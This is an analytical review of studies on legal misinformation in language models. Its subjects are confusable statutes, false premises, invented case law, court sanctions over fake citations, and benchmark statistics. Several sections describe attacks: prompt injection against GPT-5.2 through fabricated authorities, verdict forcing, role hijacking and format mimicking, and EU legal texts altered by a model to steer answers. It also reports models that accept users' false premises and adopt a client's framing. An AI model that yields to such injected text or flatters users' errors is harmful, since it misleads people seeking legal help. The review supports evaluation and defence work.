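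Models that reason at length before they answer can still choose a similar but wrong charge. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025), which covers OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, gives an example under the heading "Confusing the Crimes". The defendants leased vehicles, forged IOUs and sold the vehicles. The model considered both fraud and contract fraud, recited the definition of contract fraud and wrongly chose it because the deception had taken place during a lease. A lease is a contract, so the provision's wording fit reasonably well. In a case like this, an inapplicable statute in the prompt could determine which charge a model chooses. *GLARE* (2025) attributes such errors to gaps in models' legal knowledge, which it finds for confusing charges as well as rare ones.

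### From the right article to the right paragraph

Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation, as a test of models on paragraphs within single articles shows. *CLEAR* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a task called Legal Paragraph Prediction, in which a model reads the facts of a case and must name both the article that applies and the paragraph within it. The dataset contains 20,004 Chinese criminal cases covering 47 paragraphs of 20 articles, and doctoral students of law checked the labels.

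In one example, a man named Zhang drove to a police checkpoint after drinking, forced his way through and injured an officer. Paragraph 1 of Article 277 covers anyone who uses violence or threats to obstruct state officials in their duties, and paragraph 5 covers anyone who violently attacks a police officer on duty. Paragraph 1 seems to fit because a police officer is also a state official, but paragraph 5 fits better because it specifically mentions the police.

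The models found the article far more often than the paragraph. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. In the "no examples" columns, the model reasoned step by step without seeing any solved cases.

| Model | Article, no examples | Paragraph, no examples | Article, with examples | Paragraph, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.8 | 18.2 | 66.6 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4 | 45.4 | 84.8 | 53.7 |
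| OpenAI o1-preview | 79.6 | 45.2 | 86.8 | 51.6 |

Some of the gap is inevitable because there are more paragraphs than articles to choose from. DeepSeek-V3's first choice was the right paragraph 51.4% of the time, but when it could name two candidates, they included the right one 77.5% of the time. For o1-preview, the figure rose from 49.7% to 75.3%. In about a quarter of cases, the right paragraph was the model's second choice. More than 70% of the candidates that these models named belonged to the correct article, so the wrong answers were not scattered among the 47 paragraphs.

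This may be the best explanation of why J&H's attacks worked. If a model's two leading candidates are the right provision and a similar one, a small push will reverse their order. Both the text and the name of the similar statute provide that push. An unrelated statute, such as one on bribery, would have to move an unlikely candidate to the top, which should be much harder. Hu and colleagues chose their wrong statutes from similar charges, so their results don't show how much harm an unrelated one would do.

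Xu and colleagues also checked whether the models did not know the law. They gave each model an article and paragraph number and asked for the text. Three legal experts rated the replies between 4.5 and 4.8 out of 5. The experts gave lower ratings, from 3.3 to 4.0, to questions the models had written to tell two paragraphs apart. The models recited provisions well but were worse at identifying which differences between two provisions mattered, and much worse at picking the one that applied.

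Adding similar solved cases from a search system to the prompt slightly lowered accuracy, from 49.7% to 48.4% for o1-preview and from 51.4% to 48.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Xu and colleagues suggest that similar cases may mislead the model. However, both models' F1 scores rose slightly, so the harm is clear only for the three weaker models in the test (Qwen2.5-14B and two specialised legal models, Lexi-Law and DISC-Law), whose accuracy and F1 scores both fell.

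A retrieved case can also be correct and still not help the model. In one example, a village party secretary named Wu had exaggerated the area of some land to obtain state compensation. The correct provision was Article 382, paragraph 2, which covers people whom the state entrusts with managing its property. The search returned a similar case about a village chief, correctly labelled with the same paragraph, but the model still chose paragraph 1, which covers state officials. Both paragraphs lead to a conviction for embezzlement, so although the table counts this as an error, it would not have changed the charge against Wu.

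Xu and colleagues' system makes the comparison explicit. A small classifier first proposes a few candidate paragraphs. A language model then writes a question that distinguishes them, such as whether the accused was entrusted with state property, answers it from the facts, and chooses a paragraph. This method raised accuracy to 70.0% with DeepSeek-V3 and 69.7% with o1-preview.

Much of the performance came from the classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled cases and reached 64.0% by itself, well ahead of either large model working alone. When Xu and colleagues had the language models propose the candidates instead, F1 fell from 67.3% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Leaving out the separating question lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by only about three points, but lowered the weaker Qwen2.5-14B's by nearly seven.

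### What has changed since

No one seems to have published a rerun of J&H's statute and charge-name attacks on newer models, as of December 2026, so it is unknown whether a current model would still lose 30% of its accuracy when given a neighbouring statute. Chen and colleagues come closest. They list similar but inapplicable statutes and wrong charge names among the inputs that a model should resist, but they do not report separate results for either in their attacks on the newer GPT-5.2.

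Their results without any attack give some indirect evidence. They asked models to list all the statutes that apply to each case in LeCaRDv2. Excluding general provisions on matters like surrender, GPT-4o found 73% of the provisions that applied and GPT-5.2 found 81%. Precision improved less, from 67% to 71%, so about three in ten of the specific provisions that GPT-5.2 named did not apply, although nobody had suggested them. On a second collection, which treats each suspect separately, GPT-5.2's precision was 80% and GPT-4o's was 67%.

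On LeCaRDv2, GPT-5.2 also depended less than GPT-4o on being given the correct law. When Chen and colleagues supplied the right statutes, GPT-4o's typical error in predicting the sentence fell from 32.8 to 22.7 months, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 14.5 to 13.9. On the second collection, GPT-5.2's error fell from 28.5 to 23.9 months with the right statutes, while GPT-4o's rose from 41.7 to 50.4.

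A model that knows the law better has less to gain from being given a correct statute. It should also be harder to mislead with a wrong one, but that is only a guess. The models that Xu and colleagues tested could recite the provisions almost perfectly, yet they still chose the wrong paragraph about half the time.

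## Invented authorities and false premises in the question

A question can contain a false premise about the law without quoting any legal text. Suppose the factory worker asks why Article 134 sets a minimum sentence of ten years. The article sets no such minimum, so a model that explains the minimum treats nonexistent law as real. A model can compare the conditions of an inapplicable statute with the facts, but to reject a false premise it must have learned the law well enough to contradict the user.

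In a well-known example, a user asks why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, although she joined the majority. Taranukhin and Shwartz compare three replies. The first says that Ginsburg wanted to leave marriage policy to the states. This is false, but it would pass a check that its sources are real and relevant, because the judge and the decision exist. The second declines to discuss the Court's opinions without a citation, which avoids the error but leaves the user believing that she dissented. Only the third corrects the user. Experiments differ in whether they count a refusal as a success, which affects what their scores mean.

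### False dissents and overrulings

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models from 2023 on US federal cases: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. On ordinary questions about randomly chosen cases, such as who wrote the opinion, the models gave false answers between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time.

To test how models respond to false premises, the researchers asked about a judge's dissent in a real case where that judge had not dissented. They also asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it has never overruled. Each row of the table covers 1,000 cases and shows how often the models went along with the premise. The researchers counted any reply that did not supply the requested information as a success.

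| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent, Supreme Court | 69.1% | 33.8% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Dissent, courts of appeals | 84.2% | 40.8% | 98.3% | 2.1% |
| Overruling, Supreme Court | 53.1% | 82.1% | 100.0% | 2.7% |

GPT-4 accepted the false dissents about twice as often as its predecessor but the false overrulings less often. A model's resistance to one kind of false premise therefore poorly predicts its resistance to another.

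Llama 2 seems almost immune to false premises, but Dahl and colleagues found that it often rejected them on the ground that the case or judge did not exist, although all of them were real. It also answered wrongly 97% of the time when asked about 279 decisions that the Supreme Court really had overruled. So its rejection of false overrulings doesn't show that it could identify which decisions were still good law.

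The same study also tested the models on invented cases with plausible parties and citations, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, by asking whether each one was real. The results mean little without the matching results for real cases, so the next table gives both. It shows how often each model said that a case existed when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Supreme Court, real | Supreme Court, invented | District courts, real | District courts, invented |
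|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6% | 66.1% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 94.6% | 17.1% | 98.4% | 70.6% |
| Llama 2 | 69.7% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-3.5 answered that nearly every district court case existed, whether real or invented, so a user would have learned nothing from its answers. GPT-4 confirmed about four in five real cases and hardly any invented ones, so it did distinguish between them, though an invented party name such as SolarFlare Technologies may have been easier to spot than a more plausible one. Llama 2 denied every real case when the prompt included three worked examples. Dahl and colleagues think GPT-4 and Llama 2 are simply biased toward denying that a case exists, which fits this Llama 2 result but not GPT-4's results.

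All four models are now obsolete, and the best current ones seldom invent statutes. *NitiBench+* checked every section of Thai law that 33 models cited from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none, while the open model GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations. Progress is less clear in a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models cited in *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026). False citations did not consistently decline, and GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. A model that doesn't invent laws may still accept one invented by the user.

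### Wrong article numbers and repealed articles

In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations*, Alrajeh (2026) tested three newer models that were available free of charge (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B). The tests, run in July 2026, covered the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is widely discussed online, and Saudi Arabia's much less familiar Personal Data Protection Law. Alrajeh wrote 120 questions, each in Arabic and English, but usage limits meant that only 372 of the 720 planned responses were collected.

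Some questions paired a real article with the subject of a different one. For example, Alrajeh asked whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs the duty to notify the authorities of a data breach, but Article 20 covers the right to transfer one's data. In 52 responses, the models accepted the wrong article number 10 times (19.2%), rejected it 33 times (63.5%) and did neither 9 times.

With only 52 responses, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. Even that range is too narrow, because the responses came from at most 18 different questions.

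On matching questions, the models said yes to 57.7% of the pairings with the right article number and only 19.2% of those with a wrong one. This is better evidence of partial knowledge than the comparison Alrajeh uses, which is that the models did slightly better at rejecting wrong pairings than at confirming right ones. Alrajeh infers from this that the models had partial knowledge and weren't merely contrary, but a contrary model would produce the same pattern.

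Other questions were traps that no article of law could answer. The prompt allowed the models to reply "no such article" or say they were unsure. They correctly declined in 89.3% of the GDPR traps but only 50.0% of the Saudi ones.

Two of the Saudi traps concern mistakes that are easy to make in practice:

- **A deadline from another source.** The 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach appears in the regulations that implement the Saudi law, not in the law itself. Questions about which article of the law set deadlines of this sort led the models to name one in 66.7% of nine responses, or six of them.
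- **A repealed article.** An amendment repealed Article 32 of the Saudi law. Asked about it, the models still described its content in two of four responses.

The numbers are too small to give reliable rates, but the errors would likely have different consequences. A company that relied on the wrong article for the 72-hour limit would still report the breach on time, while one that relied on a repealed article might follow a rule that no longer exists.

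The results depended on which law the question concerned, and the language of the question made little difference. When asked directly which article covered a subject, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Their mistakes were also hard to spot. Two in five wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions were within three articles of the correct one, and the models gave 91% of all their fabricated citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1.

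### How stronger models handle a false premise

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a test of Islamic law, includes 51 questions with false premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the premises and accepted fewer than 8%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted between 18% and 25%, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%, or 44 of the 51.

Indiscriminate denial made Llama 2 look better than it was in the older study, but it cannot explain Claude's result. Claude scored between 88% and 90% on three of the four tasks that contained false premises, and those three mostly required recalling facts.

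Among the nine models tested, those that accepted more false premises tended to score lower overall, with a correlation of −0.87. This correlation and the gap between the GDPR and Saudi traps both support the idea that a model needs to know the law to contradict the user. But nine models are a small sample, and the better ones may also have had more training in disagreeing with users. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised acceptance of false premises by about 3.5 percentage points. Perhaps examples that answer every question directly encourage a model to do the same.

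GPT-OSS-120B was tested in both studies, and its results seem inconsistent at first. It produced about two fifths of the responses in the Saudi and GDPR benchmark, which would be roughly 21 of the 52 responses to false pairings. Even if all 10 acceptances came from it, its acceptance rate would be about half, far below the 86% on Islamic law.

The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. A model asked "Does Article 20 govern breach notification?" is being asked to check the pairing, while "What does Article 20 require after a breach?" assumes it, so if the pairing is false, the model has to object before answering. Alrajeh's false pairings are all presented in the first way, so the 19.2% probably understates how often these models would accept a wrong article number that a user had assumed was right. But the two studies also cover different legal subjects, and neither compared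 the two wordings on the same point of law.

A false premise can also build up over a conversation. *DLawBench* (2026) tests how models advise simulated clients over several turns and compares each client's account with the court record. It reports that models often adopt the client's framing and then look for law to support it, or invent some. If the factory worker insists that he is facing an arson charge, a model that behaves this way might prepare a detailed defence to arson without asking whether arson is the right charge.

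### The prompt-injection test on GPT-5.2

Honest users state false premises by mistake, but in an attack called prompt injection, someone deliberately adds text to a model's input to manipulate its answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding such text to Chinese criminal cases, without changing the facts, and asking for all the statutes that applied.

The test used four attacks. The fabricated authority cites a legal source that does not exist. Verdict forcing tells the model what to decide, role hijacking is meant to make it take on a different role, and format mimicking presents the added text in a format the system would normally trust. Only the fabricated authority makes a false claim about the law, so most of the test measures whether a model obeys instructions it should ignore.

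All four systems in the comparison used GPT-5.2. One was the model alone, another had instructions to reason through the legal elements step by step, and a third had worked examples. The fourth, LexGuard, is the researchers' system, which uses a logic solver to check whether a statute's conditions are met. The first four columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them.

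| System | Attack success rate | Clean-correct retention | Invariance | Attack-aware F1 | Implied clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 56.3% | 0.8% | 5.7% | 40.1% | 1.9% |
| With reasoning steps | 54.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 42.1% | 2.2% |
| With worked examples | 53.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| LexGuard | 49.9% | 15.7% | 26.0% | 55.9% | 31.3% |

As defined earlier, retention is B / N, and one minus the attack success rate is B / C. Dividing the first by the second gives C / N, the share of cases that the system got right before the attack. For GPT-5.2 alone, this is 0.0082 / (1 − 0.5625), or about 1.9%. This calculation assumes that Chen and colleagues calculated both rates from the same pool of cases.

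Even without an attack, the plain model appears to have named exactly the right set of statutes in only about one case in fifty. Its 56.3% attack success rate applies only to those few cases.

LexGuard's retention rate is about 19 times that of the plain model. Its implied clean accuracy is about 17 times as high, so nearly all of the difference in retention comes from answering more cases correctly in the first place rather than from greater resistance. The two models' attack success rates, which account for the difference in clean accuracy, are only 6.4 percentage points apart.

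Chen and colleagues also break LexGuard's results down by attack and by dataset. Converting their percentages into cases gives the following numbers of correct answers that became wrong:

| Attack | LeCaRDv2 | LEEC |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Verdict forcing | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Role hijacking | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Format mimicking | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

The reported 50% success rate for fabricated authorities on LeCaRDv2 is based on only four cases. Of the 38 pairs of clean and attacked cases, LexGuard answered four correctly in the clean version (10.5%), and two of those four went wrong under attack. Two out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Across both datasets, the breakdown contains just seven cases with a correct answer that an invented authority could have changed, and four of those answers became wrong.

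The breakdown also contradicts the overall results for LexGuard. Attack success rates in the breakdown range from 50% to 100%, so they cannot average to the overall rate of 49.9%. Across the whole breakdown, 17 of 26 correct answers became wrong, a rate of 65%. Clean accuracy in the breakdown is at most 11.4%, while the overall figures imply 31.3%. The highest F1 in the breakdown is 35.0%, while the overall F1 is 55.9%.

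In a smaller discrepancy, the table lists 30 to 32 pairs for each attack on LEEC, but the percentages only fit totals of 37 to 39. For instance, 7.7% is three cases out of 39, but no whole number of cases out of 32 gives 7.7%. The overall figures may come from a larger set of cases or a more lenient scoring rule, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

In the invariance figures, GPT-5.2 alone gave a different set of statutes in about 94% of pairs, but adding or dropping one minor provision is enough to count as a change. Chen and colleagues report no second run of the unaltered prompts, so it is unclear how many of these changes would have happened without an attack.

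The test therefore shows that added text can turn some of LexGuard's correct answers into wrong ones, but it does not reliably show how often this happens or whether an invented ruling does more harm than a blunt instruction. It also has no separate results for wrong charge names or inapplicable statutes.

### Invented cases in court

People accept invented law as well, and courts have recorded many examples. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

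Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the October figure comes from Demir. In mid-November, Hicks put the total at more than 2,000 and noted that most of the decisions involved people representing themselves. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

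Some of this growth comes from finding older decisions. Of the 2,203 matters, 1,264 date from 2026 and 939 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. With some exceptions, the database includes a matter only if a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and an allegation alone is not enough. It therefore omits fake citations that judges did not notice or write about.

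In 933 of the matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. As with the 30-day appeal rule, checking that the authority exists would not reveal this kind of error. One entry can record several kinds of error, and many of these filings also contained invented cases.

The most relevant entries for comparison with AI models are those in which the decision-maker relied on the invented law. The Georgia divorce order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) was an early case. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in another, *Payne v. State*, and sent the case back. Charlotin records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. The penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court. On 22 April, Quebec's Superior Court had annulled an arbitrator's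 award because it relied on nonexistent authorities, including four cases and a scholarly work.

Hu and colleagues assumed in J&H that a wrong statute or charge name would not mislead a competent judge. These rulings show that invented authorities sometimes do mislead judges, perhaps because even an expert may not know whether an unfamiliar precedent is real.

The rulings do not show whether judges accept invented cases more or less often than models do. Nobody has counted how often judges see an invented case and reject it without comment, so there is no human acceptance rate to compare with GPT-4's or GPT-5's. Judges can also look up a doubtful citation, which Dahl and colleagues' models could not do. A fairer comparison would give judges and models the same brief and legal database, and record whether they checked the citations before relying on them.

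## Altered legal texts supplied as context

An altered authority is a real legal text whose content someone has changed. It passes any check that the source exists, so only a comparison with the official wording reveals the change. Molfetta and colleagues tested how models handle real EU acts with altered content, in the same study where they hid the questions and showed models only the answer options.

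The LEGAL-LINK-EU test has 1,127 multiple-choice questions, each about a pair of acts from EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, which records how the two acts relate. One act may repeal the other expressly, repeal it by implication, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, extend its validity or extend its application. Each of these seven relations has 161 questions, and the acts date from 1953 to 2025.

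A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, wrote the questions. Its instructions required every question to draw on both acts and to place the scenario on a boundary, such as the last lawful day or a catch of exactly two tonnes. General legal knowledge was not supposed to be enough to answer the questions. Three other models then audited 100 of them and rated 80 as requiring reasoning about time, relations between rules or something harder. The paper does not report how often these auditors agreed with the answer key or describe any check by lawyers. The key is probably mostly right, since one tested model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with it 97.5% of the time when given the documents. But that model belongs to the same family as the one that wrote the questions.

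Each model answered the questions under three conditions:

- **No documents.** The model relies on memory.
- **True documents.** The prompt contains the text of both acts, about 2,300 words on average.
- **Altered documents.** The prompt contains changed versions of about the same length.

The last two conditions share a prompt, including its warning that the texts may mislead.

### How the researchers altered the law

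Gemini 3 Flash Preview also made the alterations, following instructions that described four strategies:

- **Time.** Change the date on which a rule takes effect or the period in which it applies.
- **Scope.** Change whom or what a rule covers, including its territory and exceptions.
- **Relations between rules.** Change which rule prevails or which depends on another.
- **Distracting context.** Add related details that suggest a wrong interpretation.

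The altering model could combine these strategies or create others, so the study has no separate score for each one. Its results therefore don't show whether a false date misleads models more than a false exception.

One example question is about which fishing quota rules applied to herring and saithe, a relative of cod, on 30 December 1983, after a new regulation had entered into force. The new regulation replaced the saithe rules but left herring under an earlier one, Regulation 198/83. One wrong option is that "31983R3624" governs both fish because it repeals all the earlier catch regulations of that year. According to EUR-Lex's *Frequently asked questions* (2018), the 3 in such a code stands for legislation, 1983 is the year, R means regulation and 3624 is the act's number.

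The altered version supports that wrong option without stating it. Its title contains the word "UNIFORM", a new clause applies the regulation to all fishing voyages completed on or after its publication, and another addition makes it replace "all temporary arrangements". The provisions on herring remain, but in a different place. The code is unchanged, so checking that the regulation exists would not reveal the changes.

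Other alterations are much smaller. The original text of one provision required the Commission to inform the Council once a sum reached 2,800 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro). The altered text raises the threshold to 2,900 million and adds invented wording about a decision, which supports the wrong answer that no notice is due. Because the questions deliberately test boundary cases, changing one number can reverse the answer.

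The model that altered the texts also had the question, the options and the correct answer. The test therefore resembles an attack by someone who knows exactly what the user will ask, and it is much harder than handling the outdated law that an ordinary search may return. In a case like the ECU threshold, the answer marked wrong may even be correct according to the text in the prompt. A model could give the answer marked correct only by recalling the genuine figure, or by treating the document as unreliable and guessing well.

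### Results for seven models

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | No documents | True documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
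| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

True documents raised every model's accuracy by 21 to 36 points, while altered documents lowered it by 15 to 57 points compared with having no documents.

Six of the seven models scored below 25%, the score expected from blind guessing, and with 1,127 questions this is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the alterations had only confused the models, their scores should have fallen towards 25%. Scores of 13% or 14% mean that the altered text led the models to choose wrong options, as its author intended.

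Gemini answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory and 14.0% correctly with altered documents. With those documents, it therefore missed at least 56.5 of the original 70.5 percentage points, or 80% of the questions it had got right from memory. This minimum assumes that it had also got every question in the 14.0% right from memory. For Llama, the same calculation gives at least 32%.

In tests of GPT-OSS 20B, Molfetta and colleagues also varied how much of the text they altered. They divided the documents into chunks and changed between 20% and 100% of them. The model's accuracy was 88.4% with true documents and 53.9% with no documents. It was 35.7% with 20% of the chunks altered and 14.8% with all of them altered, averaged over three runs. Most of the drop in accuracy came from altering the first 20%, which was enough to make the model less accurate than it was with no documents.

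In the main test the altered documents replace the true ones, so the model cannot compare the two versions. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts containing only a false statement with prompts that also contained the true one. It used 959 general questions, 400 of them about the minimum wage in a US state on a given date, and looked at those that each of six open models answered correctly from memory. The false statement alone led the models to the answer it supported in 75.4% of cases. Adding the true statement reduced this to 21.0%, with a rate of 38.1% when the false statement came first and 3.9% when the true one did.

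A legal search system that returned the official text alongside an altered copy might therefore mislead far fewer models than LEGAL-LINK-EU suggests. But the statements in *MisleadQA* are short and openly contradict each other, and finding a moved herring provision in two long regulations is harder.

### Results by legal relation

Averaging the seven models' scores for each relation gives the following percentages. The last column shows the lowest and highest score of any model.

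| The newer act | True documents | Altered documents | Range when altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the application of the older one | 85.3 | 36.7 | 29.2–46.6 |
| Makes it obsolete | 87.5 | 23.3 | 12.9–42.9 |
| Corrects it | 83.9 | 18.4 | 12.8–29.2 |
| Repeals it expressly | 81.6 | 13.6 | 7.1–28.6 |
| Completes it | 85.9 | 13.0 | 7.5–21.7 |
| Repeals it by implication | 84.6 | 12.9 | 4.7–26.1 |
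| Extends its validity | 90.5 | 12.4 | 7.0–27.3 |

Implied repeal produced the largest single fall. Gemini answered 98.8% of these questions correctly with true documents and 4.7% with altered ones.

The models' scores with true documents don't show that implied repeal is a special weakness. Molfetta and colleagues argue that models cope well with explicit relations, such as one act completing another, but lack the temporal logic for implied repeals. Their evidence is Llama's score of 62.1% on implied repeals with true documents, but Llama also scored 62.1% on express repeals. The seven models averaged three points higher on implied repeals than on express ones, and Gemini did better on implied repeals than on completion.

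Under attack, every model scored highest on the extension of application relation, staying above 25%. The amount of rewriting does not seem to explain this. These documents kept about as much of their original wording and order as those on extension of validity (0.70 and 0.71 on a measure of similarity), yet the models' average accuracy was 36.7% on the first and 12.4% on the second. The models may have known more of these answers beforehand, but the paper does not give scores by relation for the condition without documents, which would settle this.

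### Three indices and what they measure

The study combines the three accuracies, each expressed as a fraction of 1, into indices. R is accuracy from memory, G is accuracy with true documents, and A is accuracy with altered documents.

| Index | Formula | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding inefficiency | 1 − (G − R) / (1 − R) | (1 − G) / (1 − R) |
| Parametric override | 1 − (R − A) / (1 − A) | (1 − R) / (1 − A) |
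| Citation sycophancy | 1 − (G − A) / (1 − A) | (1 − G) / (1 − A) |

The first index should show how far a model fails to benefit from true documents, so a low value is good. The second should show how well the model keeps to its own "parametric" knowledge (stored in its parameters) when given false documents, and the third should show how well it resists misleading citations. A high value is good for both of these, despite their names.

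The simplified forms take one step of algebra. For citation sycophancy, putting everything over the same denominator gives

1 − (G − A) / (1 − A) = [(1 − A) − (G − A)] / (1 − A) = (1 − G) / (1 − A)

The index is the error rate with true documents divided by the error rate with altered ones. For Gemini, it is (1 − 0.975) / (1 − 0.140) = 0.025 / 0.860, or 2.9%. Of the other two indices, grounding inefficiency is 0.025 / 0.295 = 8.5% and parametric override is 0.295 / 0.860 = 34.3%. Multiplying these two gives 2.9% again because 1 − R cancels out, so the third index adds no information to the first two.

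The larger problem is that a model can get a worse citation sycophancy index just by using true documents better. GPT-OSS 20B and 120B were almost equally accurate under attack, at 13.7% and 13.4%, but their indices are 13.4% and 8.7%. If the 120B model had been 88.4% accurate with true documents, like the 20B model, its index would also have been 13.4%. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the 120B model's greater accuracy with true documents.

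On this measure, a model that answered every question correctly with true documents would score zero, the worst possible value, even if altered documents misled it on only one question in a hundred. One that ignored all documents would score 100%, whether it knew the law or guessed.

Parametric override has a similar flaw. If two models are equally accurate under attack, the one that was more accurate from memory gets the worse score. The index is also meant to measure how often false text displaces correct knowledge, but it uses only overall accuracies, which don't show which answers changed. The attack success rate from the earlier 100-case example would measure this directly if the answers from memory served as the clean run.

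### Are larger models easier to mislead?

Molfetta and colleagues report that resistance to misleading text falls as models grow. They point out that GPT-OSS 120B scored only 13.4% with altered documents, while the much smaller Qwen-3 8B scored 20.3%. But these models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size. Two pairs in the study allow a cleaner comparison:

| Model family | Sizes | Altered legal documents | Altered medical passages |
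|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 4B to 8B | 17.7% to 20.3% | 11.0% to 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B to 120B | 13.7% to 13.4% | 51.5% to 54.8% |

The larger model did better in three of the four comparisons and worse in the fourth by 0.3 points, or about three questions out of 1,127. Models of equal size can differ much more. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 8B were 11.5 points apart on the altered legal documents. A model's family or training therefore seems to matter more here than its size. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that training in extended reasoning may play a part.

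Llama's relatively high score is also weak evidence that it resists misleading texts. It made the least use of true documents, and a model that has trouble following legal texts will sometimes fail to follow a misleading one. Random answers would earn 25%, so a model that misunderstands the altered text can outscore one that follows it correctly.

Research outside law gives mixed evidence on whether larger models are less easily misled by context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put false statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a query and measured how much each one raised the model's internal score for the wrong word. Within one model family, the increase fell from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. But the larger models were more likely to copy a random word unrelated to the query.

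Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models several worked examples of a false scientific rule, then asked a question about the real world. They measured how often a model chose the true answer over the one that the false rule implied. This rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1% as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Recent commercial models were also misled, with GPT-5.6 Sol choosing the true answer 55.1% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. The form of the falsehood may explain why the two studies disagree. A bare claim about Germany's capital contradicts a familiar fact, while a series of consistent examples sets a pattern for the model to continue. An altered regulation differs from both because the model may never have learned the original.

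The legal results do support a narrower version of the claim, which is that a model with more knowledge has more to lose. By the same calculation as for LLaMA3 and the wrong statute, a search system that supplies the true documents with probability *p* and altered ones otherwise improves on memory only if

*p* > (R − A) / (G − A)

The threshold is 42% for Qwen-3 4B, 62% for GPT-OSS 120B and 68% for Gemini. So the more accurate a model is on legal questions without searching, the more reliable its document collection has to be before searching it helps. This would be true even if every model were equally easy to mislead.

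### Is law more fragile than medicine?

The study's other main claim is that models follow false text more often in law than in medicine. The medical comparison uses MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with background passages written by another language model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview altered these passages too, for example by changing the symptoms, the test results or the explanation of how a disease works. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

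| Model | No passage | Original passage | Altered passage | Altered legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 | 14.0 |

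Of the seven models, only Gemini and the two GPT-OSS models did better on altered medicine than on altered law. Gemini's advantage was under five points, while the GPT-OSS gaps were large. Average accuracy across all seven was 25.7% in medicine and 18.6% in law, but without the GPT-OSS models it was 14.7% in medicine and 20.7% in law. The higher overall average in medicine seems to be due more to something about GPT-OSS than to anything about medicine.

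The graph of gradual alteration is misleading for the same reason. It shows that GPT-OSS 20B held up much better in medicine than in law, with its medical accuracy falling from 65.2% to 50.5% as the altered share rose from 20% to 100%. The paper presents this model as representative of its size, but a graph for Mistral or Llama would have ended with higher accuracy in law than in medicine.

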